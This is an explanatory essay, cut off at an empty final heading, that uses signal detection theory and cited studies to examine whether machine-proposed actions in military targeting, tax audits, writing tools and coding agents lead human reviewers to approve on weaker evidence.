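# When machine-generated candidate actions lower the bar for human action

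## What does it mean for machine suggestions to lower the bar for human action?

In armies, police forces, tax offices and software teams, computer systems now propose specific actions, and people make the formal decision to approve or reject them. The systems often find far more cases to decide on than human staff could. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, for example, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform that uses AI to pick out possible targets in sensor data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington research institute, puts that at ten times what was possible before the system.

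Machine suggestions lower the bar for human action only if people approve actions on weaker grounds than before. A rise in the number of strikes, however steep, does not establish this, because officers may have found ten times as many targets that met their usual standard, or they may have begun, with a long list in front of them, to approve targets they would once have turned down.

### The basic terms

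A candidate action, or candidate, is a specific action that a machine proposes and a person may approve or reject, such as striking a particular vehicle, auditing a particular tax return, or running a particular command. A candidate is sound if the reviewer ought to approve it by the standard the institution set in advance, and unsound if the reviewer ought to reject it. The standard is set in advance because otherwise reviewers whose standards had slipped would be judged correct by those lower standards.

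The acceptance threshold, or "the bar", is the least evidence or merit at which a person approves a candidate. A candidate that only just clears it is a marginal case. The actions added by lowering the bar are all marginal cases that used to fall short.

The base rate and the yield are easy to mix up. The base rate is the share of candidates on the machine's list that are sound before anyone reviews them, while the yield is the share of actions taken after review that prove justified. If police search 100 people from the list and find weapons on 30, the yield is 30%, whatever share of the people on the full list were carrying a weapon.

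Reviewing capacity is the time and attention available for checking candidates. If proposals rise tenfold and staff numbers do not, each proposal gets about a tenth of the attention. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional human rights commission that the person making the final decision does not necessarily have the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS is more optimistic and holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of judgment.

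### Four routes from more proposals to more action

The simplest way machine suggestions lead to more action is by giving reviewers more candidates. Even if reviewers apply the same standard as before, more candidates pass. A tax office that used to look at 100 returns and now looks at 1,000 will open more audits even if every auditor is as strict as ever.

The bar itself can also drop. A reviewer correctly sees that the case for a candidate action is weak but approves it anyway, even though the same case would not have been enough a year earlier.

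Or reviewers may become worse at telling sound candidates from unsound ones. They would still describe their standard the same way, but with thirty seconds per case instead of five minutes, they misread more cases. They then reject some sound candidates and approve some unsound ones. When most candidates on the list are unsound, the net effect is more action.

Finally, the machine may bring in people or acts that nobody used to consider. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Until the software detected the vehicle, there was no decision to make about it, so no reviewer had relaxed a standard for it.

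These routes probably often operate together in real institutions. Telling them apart requires a measure of the bar that does not also reflect the reviewer's skill or the length of the list.

### How signal detection theory separates the bar from skill

Signal detection theory can measure this bar. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example by asking listeners whether a faint tone was present. They later applied it to memory, lie detection, jury verdicts and medical diagnosis (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it for people who oversee AI.

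In the theory, a reviewer forms an impression of how strong each candidate is. Sound candidates seem stronger on average, but impressions vary enough that some unsound candidates look better than some sound ones. The reviewer chooses a level of apparent strength, called the bar, and approves every candidate above it.

The hit rate, H, is the share of sound candidates that the reviewer approves, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unsound candidates they approve. A lower bar raises both rates. To raise H while reducing F, the reviewer has to get better at telling sound candidates from unsound ones.

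Two formulas turn these rates into separate measures of skill and of the bar:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. z(90%) is about +1.28 because 90% of the area lies to the left of that point, and by symmetry z(10%) is about −1.28.

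Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impressions that sound and unsound candidates make on the reviewer. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the distance of the bar from the midpoint between those two averages. A reviewer whose c is zero leans neither way, and one whose c is negative says yes more readily. The criterion can change while sensitivity stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones.

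The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect, and when it fails, d' changes even if only the bar has moved. A slight change in d' alongside a large change in c is therefore poor evidence that anyone's skill has changed.

### From 100 candidates to 1,000

Suppose a machine proposes 100 candidate actions, of which 20 are sound. Reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. They therefore approve 18 sound actions and 8 unsound ones, so 31% of the 26 approved actions are unsound.

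Now suppose the machine proposes 1,000 candidates by including ones it ranks lower. Only 100 are sound, so the base rate falls from 20% to 10%. The reviewers apply the same bar as before and approve 90 sound candidates and 90 unsound ones. Half of the 180 resulting actions are wrong because the base rate fell. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates had been sound, the same reviewers would have taken 260 actions, with 31% of them wrong as before.

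If the bar also drops, so that reviewers approve 98% of the sound candidates and 30% of the unsound ones, the same 1,000 candidates lead to 368 actions, of which 73% are wrong. Sensitivity barely changes, at about 2.6, while c falls from 0 to about −0.76. Of the 188 actions added to the original 180, only 8 are sound.

In the last row of the table, reviewers get the same long list and keep the same bar, but they have become worse at telling candidates apart.

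| Case | Candidates | Sound | H | F | Actions | Share of actions wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 100 | 20 | 90% | 10% | 26 | 31% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Long list, reviewers unchanged | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 10% | 180 | 50% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Long list, lower bar | 1,000 | 100 | 98% | 30% | 368 | 73% | 2.58 | −0.76 |
| Long list, weaker discrimination | 1,000 | 100 | 85% | 15% | 220 | 61% | 2.07 | 0 |

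Every row with the long list has more actions than before, and a larger share of them are wrong. An institution that tracked only those two figures could not tell which row described it.

The arithmetic also depends on the added candidates being similar to the old ones, and a real machine's candidates may not be. If the machine adds proposals that anyone would reject, F falls even though the reviewers have not changed. If it adds unsound candidates with persuasive write-ups, F rises, again without any change in the reviewers. A fair comparison of H and F before and after therefore needs candidates of the same kind at both times.

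### Why each route needs its own remedy

A manager who learns that the share of wrong actions has risen from 31% to 50% might order reviewers back to the old standard. For the reviewers in the table's second row, the order would change nothing, because they never left that standard. The list has changed, so the obvious repair is to make the machine hold back its weaker proposals. The alternative is to ask reviewers to be stricter than they have ever been. They would have to raise c to about +0.48 to bring wrong actions back down to 31%, and they would then approve 79 of the 100 sound candidates instead of 90. If the list has grown without getting worse, nothing may need repair, but the institution still has to decide whether it wants ten times as many audits or strikes.

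Where the bar has dropped, reviewers need to return to their old standard. A written minimum of evidence or feedback on candidates they should have rejected could help. Extra time and better information are less relevant, since these reviewers can still tell good candidates from bad ones about as well as before.

The opposite advice applies when reviewers have become worse at telling sound candidates from unsound ones. Reviewers in the table's last row need more time for each case, better information or fewer cases. If they instead become stricter until they again approve no more than 10% of unsound candidates, they will also approve only about 79 of the 100 sound ones. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from factories, where quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items later in a shift. This usually happens because the inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty, and managers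 have adopted remedies for this that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined.

When the machine's list includes new kinds of people or acts, no individual reviewer can settle whether they should be under review at all. Reviewers may be skillfully applying the agreed standard to people the institution never meant to review. In that case the institution needs a rule about whom or what the machine may propose, and perhaps a new standard, since the old one was written for other cases.

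*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, points out that a checker's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling sound recommendations from flawed ones or because it has become more inclined to reject them, and that these two causes have opposite implications for design. The study's signs are also reversed, because it counts the correct rejection of a flawed recommendation as a hit. A more negative criterion c therefore means that the checker rejects recommendations more readily.

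### Can the bar move while performance stays the same?

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI recommendations can lower people's bar for saying that something is present. In the study, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words full of misleading cues. One group worked alone, three saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra material, and one got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The criterion c, which measures the bar, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three recommendation groups than in the group that worked alone. The tools-only group did not differ significantly from the group that worked alone. Neither accuracy nor d', which measures how well people discriminate, differed significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change.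 People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their bar was no more resistant to the recommendations.

The shift was modest. Participants working alone were cautious, with a c of about 1.16, and those who received recommendations were still on the cautious side. The experiment varied the kind of help people got but kept the number of cases fixed, so it did not test the effect of a large number of proposals.

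There is also evidence that people set the bar too high. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. They count following correct AI advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means poor discrimination and a high bar. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on it too little. A lower bar would have served them better. Lowering the bar is therefore not always a mistake, but it is one when it takes people below a standard that the institution had good reason to set.

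### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias, a better-known problem that overlaps with a lowered bar, is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. It arises because the advice comes from a machine, and it can occur with a single recommendation when the workload is light. Berger and colleagues note that people are especially at risk of defaulting to an AI when they know it performs better overall and when time is short. A reviewer with automation bias may believe in a high standard but never find out whether a candidate meets it, whereas a reviewer with a lowered bar may check every candidate carefully and accept weaker ones. Automation bias also makes reviewers too quick to reject an action when the machine advises against it, which a lowered bar would not explain.

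Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to each alert after seeing many, and it can move c in either direction. Some people start to ignore alerts, so H and F both fall towards zero and c rises, which is the opposite of a lowered bar. Others approve out of habit, so H and F both rise towards 100% and c falls. This looks like a lowered bar, but d' has also fallen towards zero.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. The company suspects that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate alone is consistent with either explanation. Someone who approved 97% of prompts without reading them would have a d' of 0 and a c of about −1.88, but if 97% of the commands were safe, someone who read every prompt and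 made no mistakes would also approve 97%.

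## In theory, should more candidates lower the bar or raise it?

If reviewers care only about the costs of their mistakes, a longer list gives them no reason to move the bar. Let W be the cost of a wrong action and M the cost of missing a sound one. Approving a candidate that has a chance p of being sound carries an expected cost of (1 − p)W, while rejecting it carries an expected cost of pM. Approval is the cheaper choice when

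p > W / (W + M)

If missing a tax fraud costs the public four times as much as a needless audit, the tax office should audit anyone whose chance of fraud is above 20%. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed one, officers should wait until they are 90% sure. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses the same rule as the baseline for a judge deciding whom to jail before trial.

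The number of candidates does not appear in the formula, so adding more moves the bar only if something else changes too, such as the costs, the time for each case or the reviewer's incentives.

A longer list can change p, however, because a candidate with the same evidence is less likely to be sound when a smaller share of the list is sound. In the earlier example, the reviewers kept c at 0, the point where a candidate looks equally typical of sound and unsound ones. The chance that such a candidate is sound equals the base rate, which fell from 20% to 10% when the list grew. That cutoff is now too lenient for an office that follows the 20% rule, which should raise c to about 0.32. The office would then take about 133 actions instead of 180, and 37% of them would be wrong instead of 50%.

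### Limited capacity raises the bar

The cost rule assumes that an institution can act on every candidate that passes, but often it cannot. If an office can handle only 10 cases and has 20 candidates spread evenly in merit, it acts on those above the 50th percentile. If it has 2,000 such candidates and can still handle only 10, the cutoff rises to the 99.5th percentile. The office still has no reason to act on a candidate that fails the cost rule, so its bar is the higher of the two cutoffs.

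Extra candidates raise the bar only if some of them are strong. If the machine adds 1,980 candidates that are all worse than the original ten best, the same ten win and the cut stays where it was.

The office also has to choose by merit. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models AI research and peer review. In one variant, journals have a fixed number of slots, and when too many papers would get in, the model reduces every paper's chance of acceptance by the same factor. Fewer papers get in, but weak papers make up the same share of those accepted. An audit office that worked through its list in random order until the staff ran out of time would get much the same result.

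When slots are fixed and someone screens the candidates, more candidates mean more rejections. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation of AI's effects on academic publishing, assumed that journals would not add publication slots. In the simulation, rising submissions led to backlogs and extreme rates of desk rejection, where an editor turns down a paper without sending it to reviewers. Much of this would ease if slots grew in proportion to submissions, so the pressure on the bar comes from the ratio of candidates to slots.

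Search theory, the branch of economics that studies when to stop looking, gives another reason to be choosier. Someone who needs one good option should keep looking until the expected gain from another look no longer covers its cost. Suppose the options score evenly between 0 and 100. With R as the lowest score worth accepting and k as the cost of one more look, the best R satisfies

(100 − R)² / 200 = k

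If another look subtracts 8 points, R is 60. If a machine reduces that to half a point, R rises to 90. But this applies only when accepting one option means giving up the others, as when a programmer chooses one of several fixes for a bug. It doesn't apply to an officer who can approve every target on a list.

### Choosing the best requires telling them apart

A fixed number of slots does not help much if reviewers cannot tell which candidates are best. Academic publishing has this problem now. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites publisher figures showing that submissions to Elsevier's journals rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. On one large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

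When there are more submissions than reviewers can handle, reviews become noisier. In the model in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), even a moderate increase in noise lowers the quality of accepted work by 14%. In signal detection theory, this is a loss of sensitivity, meaning that reviewers are less able to tell good papers from bad ones. A journal may therefore publish worse papers even if it rejects a larger share of submissions than before.

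Achim examines a different problem. When papers become easier to produce, the signs by which reviewers recognise good work can become less reliable. In his model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it looks. Ambitious papers used to be hard for weaker researchers to imitate. As production gets easier, the editor must either demand even broader papers, which take longer to review, or stop distinguishing between some researchers. More scrutiny goes to weaker work, and reviewers spend less time reviewing because they see less value in it. Past a certain point, verified knowledge stops growing and may decline, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

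If the editor could observe quality directly, the same fall in production costs would never reduce verified knowledge and could increase it. Much of the disagreement about volume seems to depend on whether quality can be observed directly. A detailed case file used to be a sign that an analyst had spent a day on the case, but a machine can now write one for every candidate on the list. Achim cites evidence of a similar reversal in science, where more sophisticated prose is associated with more success in getting published among human-written manuscripts, but with less among those written with the help of language models.

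Weak screening may also attract more weak candidates. Achim describes a 2026 model by Bergstrom and Gross in which extra submissions strain reviewers and make them less accurate, which encourages people to submit even more. A machine does not decide to submit more for this reason, but the people who configure it might make it do so if they notice that marginal proposals get through.

### Less time per case can push either way

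A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each candidate needs a full eight-hour day to review 1,440 of them. The cost rule does not imply that this reviewer will say yes too often.

A reviewer who learns nothing about the individual case must rely on the base rate. Under the 20% rule, the reviewer should approve every candidate unread if 30% of the list is sound, and reject every candidate if only 10% is. Time pressure pushes reviewers towards giving every candidate the same answer, and their beliefs about the list determine which answer they give. Reviewers who have heard that the machine is very accurate will probably approve everything, and they will be badly wrong if the machine has since started to include its weaker proposals.

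Reviewers can also let the queue grow. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, analysed the trade-off between running another test on one case and delaying everyone else waiting. In laboratory experiments on the same kind of problem, *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* found that people adjusted too little to the queue, stopping too early when it was short and too late when it grew. A large number of candidates could therefore produce a backlog before it produces hasty approvals, at least where nobody has set a deadline. But the experiments concern how long people investigate, not which answer they lean towards when they stop.

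Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, modelled a person who has limited attention and chooses how to allocate it, with a machine that supplies accurate but sometimes incomplete information without any effort from the person. The machine always improved the person's overall accuracy, but it could also increase false positives, so an institution could take more wrong actions even as its decisions improved on average. The machine could also lead people to put in more effort, which happened when they were under the most strain. The model does not support the common assumption that busy people with a good machine will stop thinking, although its machine is more reliable than many real ones.

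### Blame, cheap action and targets

The costs in the formula are the institution's costs. Reviewers have costs of their own, and a recommendation can change them.

McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal penalty, Δ, for people who overrule the machine and turn out to be wrong. It might be an audit, a public backlash or just a sharper sense of loss. When the machine recommends acting, a reviewer who rejects a sound candidate now pays M + Δ instead of M, so the bar becomes

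W / (W + M + Δ)

With W at 3 and M at 1, the reviewer's bar for acting should be 75%. A penalty of 2 lowers the bar to 50%. The reviewer has not misjudged anything and may know that the case is weak.

If the machine instead recommends not acting, and the same penalty applies to a wrong action taken against its advice, the bar rises to 5/6, or about 83%. A risk score that sometimes advises jail and sometimes release therefore lowers the bar for jailing some defendants and raises it for others. A system that only proposes actions lowers the bar for the people it names without usually raising it for anyone else, because leaving someone out is not usually a recommendation to leave them alone.

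In this model, each recommendation lowers the bar only for its own case, and later recommendations lower it no further than earlier ones. Volume matters because the lower bar applies to many more people. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that when a reviewer has more to lose by overruling a recommendation, the machine should, under certain regularity conditions, make that recommendation less often. Institutions that generate proposals in bulk instead make recommendations more often.

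Machines can also make it cheaper to act, for instance by drafting the audit letter or writing the code. If that cuts the loss from a wrong action from 5 to 1 while the loss from a missed one stays at 5, the bar should fall from 50% to about 17%. This is a good reason to lower the bar, as long as the institution counts more than its own savings. An audit that costs the tax office almost nothing may still cause an innocent taxpayer weeks of worry and an accountant's bill, and W should include both.

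A fixed output target raises standards when the list of candidates grows, although targets are usually blamed for lowering them. A team that has to open 26 audits can be much choosier with 1,000 candidates than with 100. But managers who see 1,000 proposals may well raise the target. In the earlier example, 180 of the 1,000 candidates cleared the old bar. If the managers ask for 300 actions, the reviewers have to approve 120 candidates they would have rejected.

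### Do solutions and spare capacity create their own use?

Two older, often-quoted theories suggest that organisations act because the means are available, but neither quite shows that a long list of candidates lowers the bar.

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations with unclear goals and changing participants, using universities as the main example. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for decisions arrive separately, and which ones get combined depends heavily on timing. The paper calls a solution "an answer actively looking for a question". By this logic, an army with software that finds vehicles will find reasons to strike them.

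They then simulated 324 situations, each with 20 problems and 10 decisions. On average the organisations made nine of the ten decisions but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. Many decisions solved nothing, because the organisation made them before any problem was attached or after the problems had moved elsewhere. Such decisions made up 45% of the total under a light load, 70% under a moderate load and 64% under a heavy one.

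The simulation supports the slogan less than it appears to. "Load" meant the effort that each problem required. Cohen and colleagues held the effect of the supply of solutions constant in the main runs, so they did not test whether more solutions lead to more decisions. The model also has nothing like strength of evidence. A decision happens once people have put enough energy into it, so there is no evidence bar for more candidates to raise or lower. The theory is more useful for explaining how a machine introduces kinds of action that nobody had been considering.

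Roemer's law, from health policy, holds that hospital beds tend to be used once they are built. The usual interpretation is that doctors admit more people when beds are available. *Bed availability and hospital utilization* (Ginsburg, 1983) reports that earlier attempts to measure the effect had found anything from no relationship to a one-to-one relationship.

In *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?*, Delamater, Messina and colleagues (2013) studied more than a million admissions in Michigan and found that people used hospitals more where more beds were available. They allowed for differences in age, income and insurance. To separate need from discretion, they also sensibly allowed for local admission rates for heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures, since doctors rarely disagree about whether those patients need a bed. But the study compares places at one time,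 and hospitals may have built more beds where people were sicker in ways the data missed.

*Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department* found no evidence that patients at two Swedish hospitals were less likely to be admitted when the wards were full, although earlier Swedish studies had found such evidence.

*Improving Access or Inducing Demand?* (Saruya and Takahashi, 2025) uses a better method to find out why empty beds fill. It relies on the timing of deaths in Japanese nursing facilities, which empties beds more or less at random. Over the next 12 weeks, the facilities filled about 84% of the vacated space by admitting more people and discharging fewer. Admissions responded most in the fullest facilities, which suggests that the main cause was relief from overcrowding. If the facilities had been seeking out extra residents to replace lost income, the response should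 have been strongest where many beds were already empty. The new residents were probably people the facilities had wanted to admit earlier.

Roemer's law is about the capacity to act, since an extra hospital bed is like an extra auditor or an extra missile. It does not describe what happens when the list of candidates gets longer. It still matters here because institutions that buy machines to find candidates often expand their capacity to act as well. With 2,000 evenly spread candidates, raising capacity from 10 actions to 1,000 lowers the cutoff from the 99.5th percentile to the 50th. As the Japanese facilities show, a lower cutoff can be welcome if the old limit was keeping out people with a good claim, but the cost rule still sets how far it should fall.

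### Three models that disagree about volume

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how a judge's responsiveness to a machine changes with experience. Responsiveness, J, is the probability that the judge follows the machine's recommendation when it differs from what the judge would have decided alone.

Three quantities describe the cases that the judge has seen so far. The share that came with a recommendation is z, the share that came with a high-risk flag is r, and the share in which the judge saw the machine make a wrong prediction is e. With b as the judge's starting responsiveness and f as a function that increases with its input, responsiveness on the next case is:

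Treatment exposure: J = b + f(z)

Capacity constraint: J = b − f(r)

Low trust: J = b − f(e)

In the exposure model, judges like to be consistent, so a tool they see on most cases becomes part of how they decide. In the capacity model, judges can respond to only so many warnings and start to discount them. In the low-trust model, judges discount the machine because they have seen it fail.

Suppose b = 0.4 and f(x) = 0.4x. A court extends its tool from half of all cases to every case and makes it more sensitive, so flags rise from 20% of cases to 60% and observed errors from 10% to 30%. J rises from 0.60 to 0.80 under the exposure model, but falls from 0.32 to 0.16 under the capacity model and from 0.36 to 0.28 under the low-trust model. The same expansion therefore makes the judge either more or less compliant, depending on which model is right. All three could also operate at once, and Raji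 and Liu leave open how they would combine.

All three inputs are shares. If a court handles ten times as many cases with the same proportions of recommendations, flags and errors, none of the models predicts any change in J. Where every candidate comes from a machine, z is already 100%, so the exposure effect cannot increase. In these models, J depends on how much of a reviewer's work comes from the machine and how often the machine raises an alarm.

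The low-trust model also holds only if the judge finds out about mistakes. As Raji and Liu point out, a court that detains someone does not see what that person would have done if released. The same is true of many machine-proposed actions, so reviewers may never get the experience that ought to make them more sceptical.

Higher responsiveness is not quite the same as a lower bar, because it can also make reviewers worse at telling sound candidates from unsound ones. Suppose reviewers on their own would approve 90% of sound candidates and 10% of unsound ones, but they follow the machine in 20% of the cases they would have rejected. If the machine recommends every candidate, they approve 92% of sound candidates and 28% of unsound ones. Their c falls from 0 to about −0.41, but d' also falls, from 2.56 to about 1.99, because they follow the machine however weak the case is.

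Raji and Liu applied the models to data from a Wisconsin court experiment to show how the choice of experimental design could distort its results. They did not test which model describes real judges. They also acknowledge that the evidence on limited capacity is mixed, since some researchers have found that people under strain rely on the machine more.

### When to expect each effect

The direction depends first on whether the institution chooses the best few candidates or approves whatever passes.

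| How the institution decides | Condition as the list grows | Predicted effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best few | Slots stay fixed, reviewers can rank, and the new candidates include strong ones | Rises |
| Choose the best few | Slots stay fixed, but candidates get them by chance or order of arrival | No change |
| Choose the best few | Slots grow faster than the list | Falls, but should stop at the cost rule |
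| Approve whatever passes | Costs, time and base rate stay the same | No change |
| Approve whatever passes | The base rate falls | Should rise |
| Approve whatever passes | Time per case shrinks | Falls if reviewers believe most candidates are sound enough, otherwise rises |
| Approve whatever passes | More candidates carry a recommendation that is risky to overrule | Falls for those candidates |
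| Approve whatever passes | Acting gets cheaper, or targets outgrow the supply of good candidates | Falls |
| Approve whatever passes | Reviewers see a larger share of flags or errors | Rises, if they start to discount the machine |

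## Do people accept weaker suggestions when they are shown more of them?

There is little direct evidence on this. Many experiments compare people who get machine suggestions with people who get none, but few vary the number of suggestions. The main ones that do measured how often people accepted suggestions, but not how many bad ones they accepted. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as what happens when good candidates become rare or when a website recommends films.

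### What happens when recommendations appear at all

The word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller is still the clearest evidence that recommendations can lower the bar. Each participant judged 20 puzzles, ten with feedback as training and ten without feedback as a test. Compared with people who had no AI, the bar, measured by c, was 0.19 lower for those who saw a bare recommendation, 0.21 lower for those who also had exploration tools, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was. The largest drop was therefore in the group that saw explanations, which designers often add to help people catch the machine's mistakes.

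The bar also fell between the training and the test in two of the three recommendation groups, but not among people who worked alone or had only the tools. This is the closest the study comes to showing an effect of quantity, because the recommendation groups had already seen ten recommendations by the test. But feedback also stopped when the test began, so they may have relied on the AI more once they were no longer told whether they were right.

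Benk and Miller conclude that people who saw recommendations required less evidence, but occasional copying could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose that people working alone spotted 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly reported 5% of those that were absent, which gives the c of 1.16 that the study measured. Suppose also that the AI was right 70% of the time, whether or not a theme was present. If people copied its answer on one puzzle in ten and kept their old standard on the rest, c would fall by 0.17 and sensitivity would fall from 0.97 to 0.90. If they copied it on one in five, c would fall by 0.31 and sensitivity would fall to 0.87. Such small changes in sensitivity would be hard to detect with ten test puzzles per person.

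If people copy a fixed share of recommendations, showing them ten times as many leads to ten times as many copied answers but doesn't lower their standards any further. If each recommendation makes people a little more lenient, their standards keep falling as they see more. The experiment can't show which of these happens, because everyone judged the same number of puzzles.

Interviews with people who wrote alongside an AI suggest why people might accept weaker suggestions. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), many participants thought of the AI's text as a template they could edit later, which appeared to lower their threshold for accepting it. Some did not feel they were making a choice, because the suggestion was already on the screen. They readily kept sentences they only loosely agreed with.

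Recommendations can also make reviewers better at their job. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave law students debt-collection cases from Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the creditor. An AI assistant told some of them whether each legal requirement was met and highlighted the passages that supported its answer. With the assistant, the 66 students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while evidence that people could check reduced this reliance. That may be why explanations did not help in the word puzzles. The students had more time than the court's attorneys, who average about four minutes a case, so the result may not hold for reviewers with a long queue.

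### Experiments that change the number of suggestions

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write four short emails each. The program suggested zero, one, three or six phrases at a time. Writers accepted a phrase 10% of the time when offered one, 15% when offered three and 19% when offered six.

Writers would accept something from longer lists more often even if their bar hadn't fallen, because a longer list has more chances to include a phrase they like. If every phrase had an independent 10% chance of being good enough, writers would have accepted something from 27% of the lists of three and 47% of the lists of six. The actual increase was much smaller, probably in part because the program put its most likely phrases first, so the extra ones were weaker.

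Writers were also less likely to choose each phrase when the list was longer. They chose the top phrase from 7.3% of the lists of three and 5.8% of the lists of six. They spent about 247 seconds on each email when shown six phrases and 188 when shown one, which does not suggest that they accepted phrases carelessly. However, they edited only 18% of the phrases they accepted when shown six, compared with 26% when shown one. Buschek and colleagues think this is because a longer list made it easier to find the right phrase.

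When people were shown six phrases instead of one, the number of words per email that came from suggestions rose from about 15 to 20, but the emails did not get significantly longer. The suggestions therefore mostly replaced words that people would have typed themselves. A count of accepted suggestions would have shown a large increase in activity, although people wrote hardly any more than before.

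Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, varied the share of decisions that came with advice. They had 455 people each make eight decisions about personal finance. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. One group got advice on all eight decisions. The other got advice on six and saw a message that no advice was available on two, picked at random from the middle of the series. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, where both groups got the same kind of advice.

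| Participants | Advice on 8 of 8 decisions | Advice on 6 of 8 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Constant advice made the self-rated experts less likely to accept suggestions. Everyone else was slightly more likely to accept them, but that difference was not statistically significant. Average acceptance, weighted by the size of the two groups, was about 64% under either arrangement, so the average alone would have shown no effect.

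The experts who got constant advice also reported more mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that weighing repeated recommendations wears confident people out, but by their own estimate this effort explains only about 2 percentage points of a 15-point gap. The constant advice was also more irritating, because on two decisions the AI told people to switch to another option even if they had already picked an equally good one. The researchers found no link between how often the AI disagreed with people and how those people responded later, but the study included only 115 self-rated experts, so it could easily have missed one.

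All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the experts who rejected it missed good options, and we can't tell whether they would have been any better at rejecting bad ones. The experiment gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, and calculating c requires both. A better test would give people short and long lists with the same mix of good and bad suggestions. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on written justification, used a suitable mix of four sound and four flawed suggestions but did not vary the number of suggestions.

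### When saying no takes more work

The effort it takes to reject a suggestion may matter more than the number of suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others, both wrong and right.

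In signal detection terms, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for accepting figures both rose, as they do when people lower the bar. As in the word puzzles, this shift could not be seen from accuracy alone, which was 68% for people who had to supply corrections and 66% for those who did not. That small gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether early errors make people suspicious. The first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all right for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Reviewers who receive a batch of weak candidates may therefore not become stricter on their own, although three figures is a very small batch. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not help either, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more of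 the errors.

Reviewers caught some types of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with scrambled or invented digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The same reviewers will therefore wrongly approve many more candidates when a machine adds subtly bad ones to a list than when it adds obviously bad ones.

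Since everyone checked ten figures, the study does not show whether the effect of extra work grows as the list gets longer. It plausibly could, because each additional bad candidate adds another correction.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a workplace where five reviewers checked AI-made video ads for errors. An AI judge had flagged 70% of all scenes for showing the product incorrectly. When the AI's findings were hidden, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague did. With the findings visible, the same reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that the others marked on the same ads. The flags seem to have brought a reviewer who demanded more evidence before calling something an error closer to the group. But there was no independent record of which scenes were wrong, so the extra marks could be false alarms or real errors that the reviewer used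 to miss.

### What happens when good candidates become rare?

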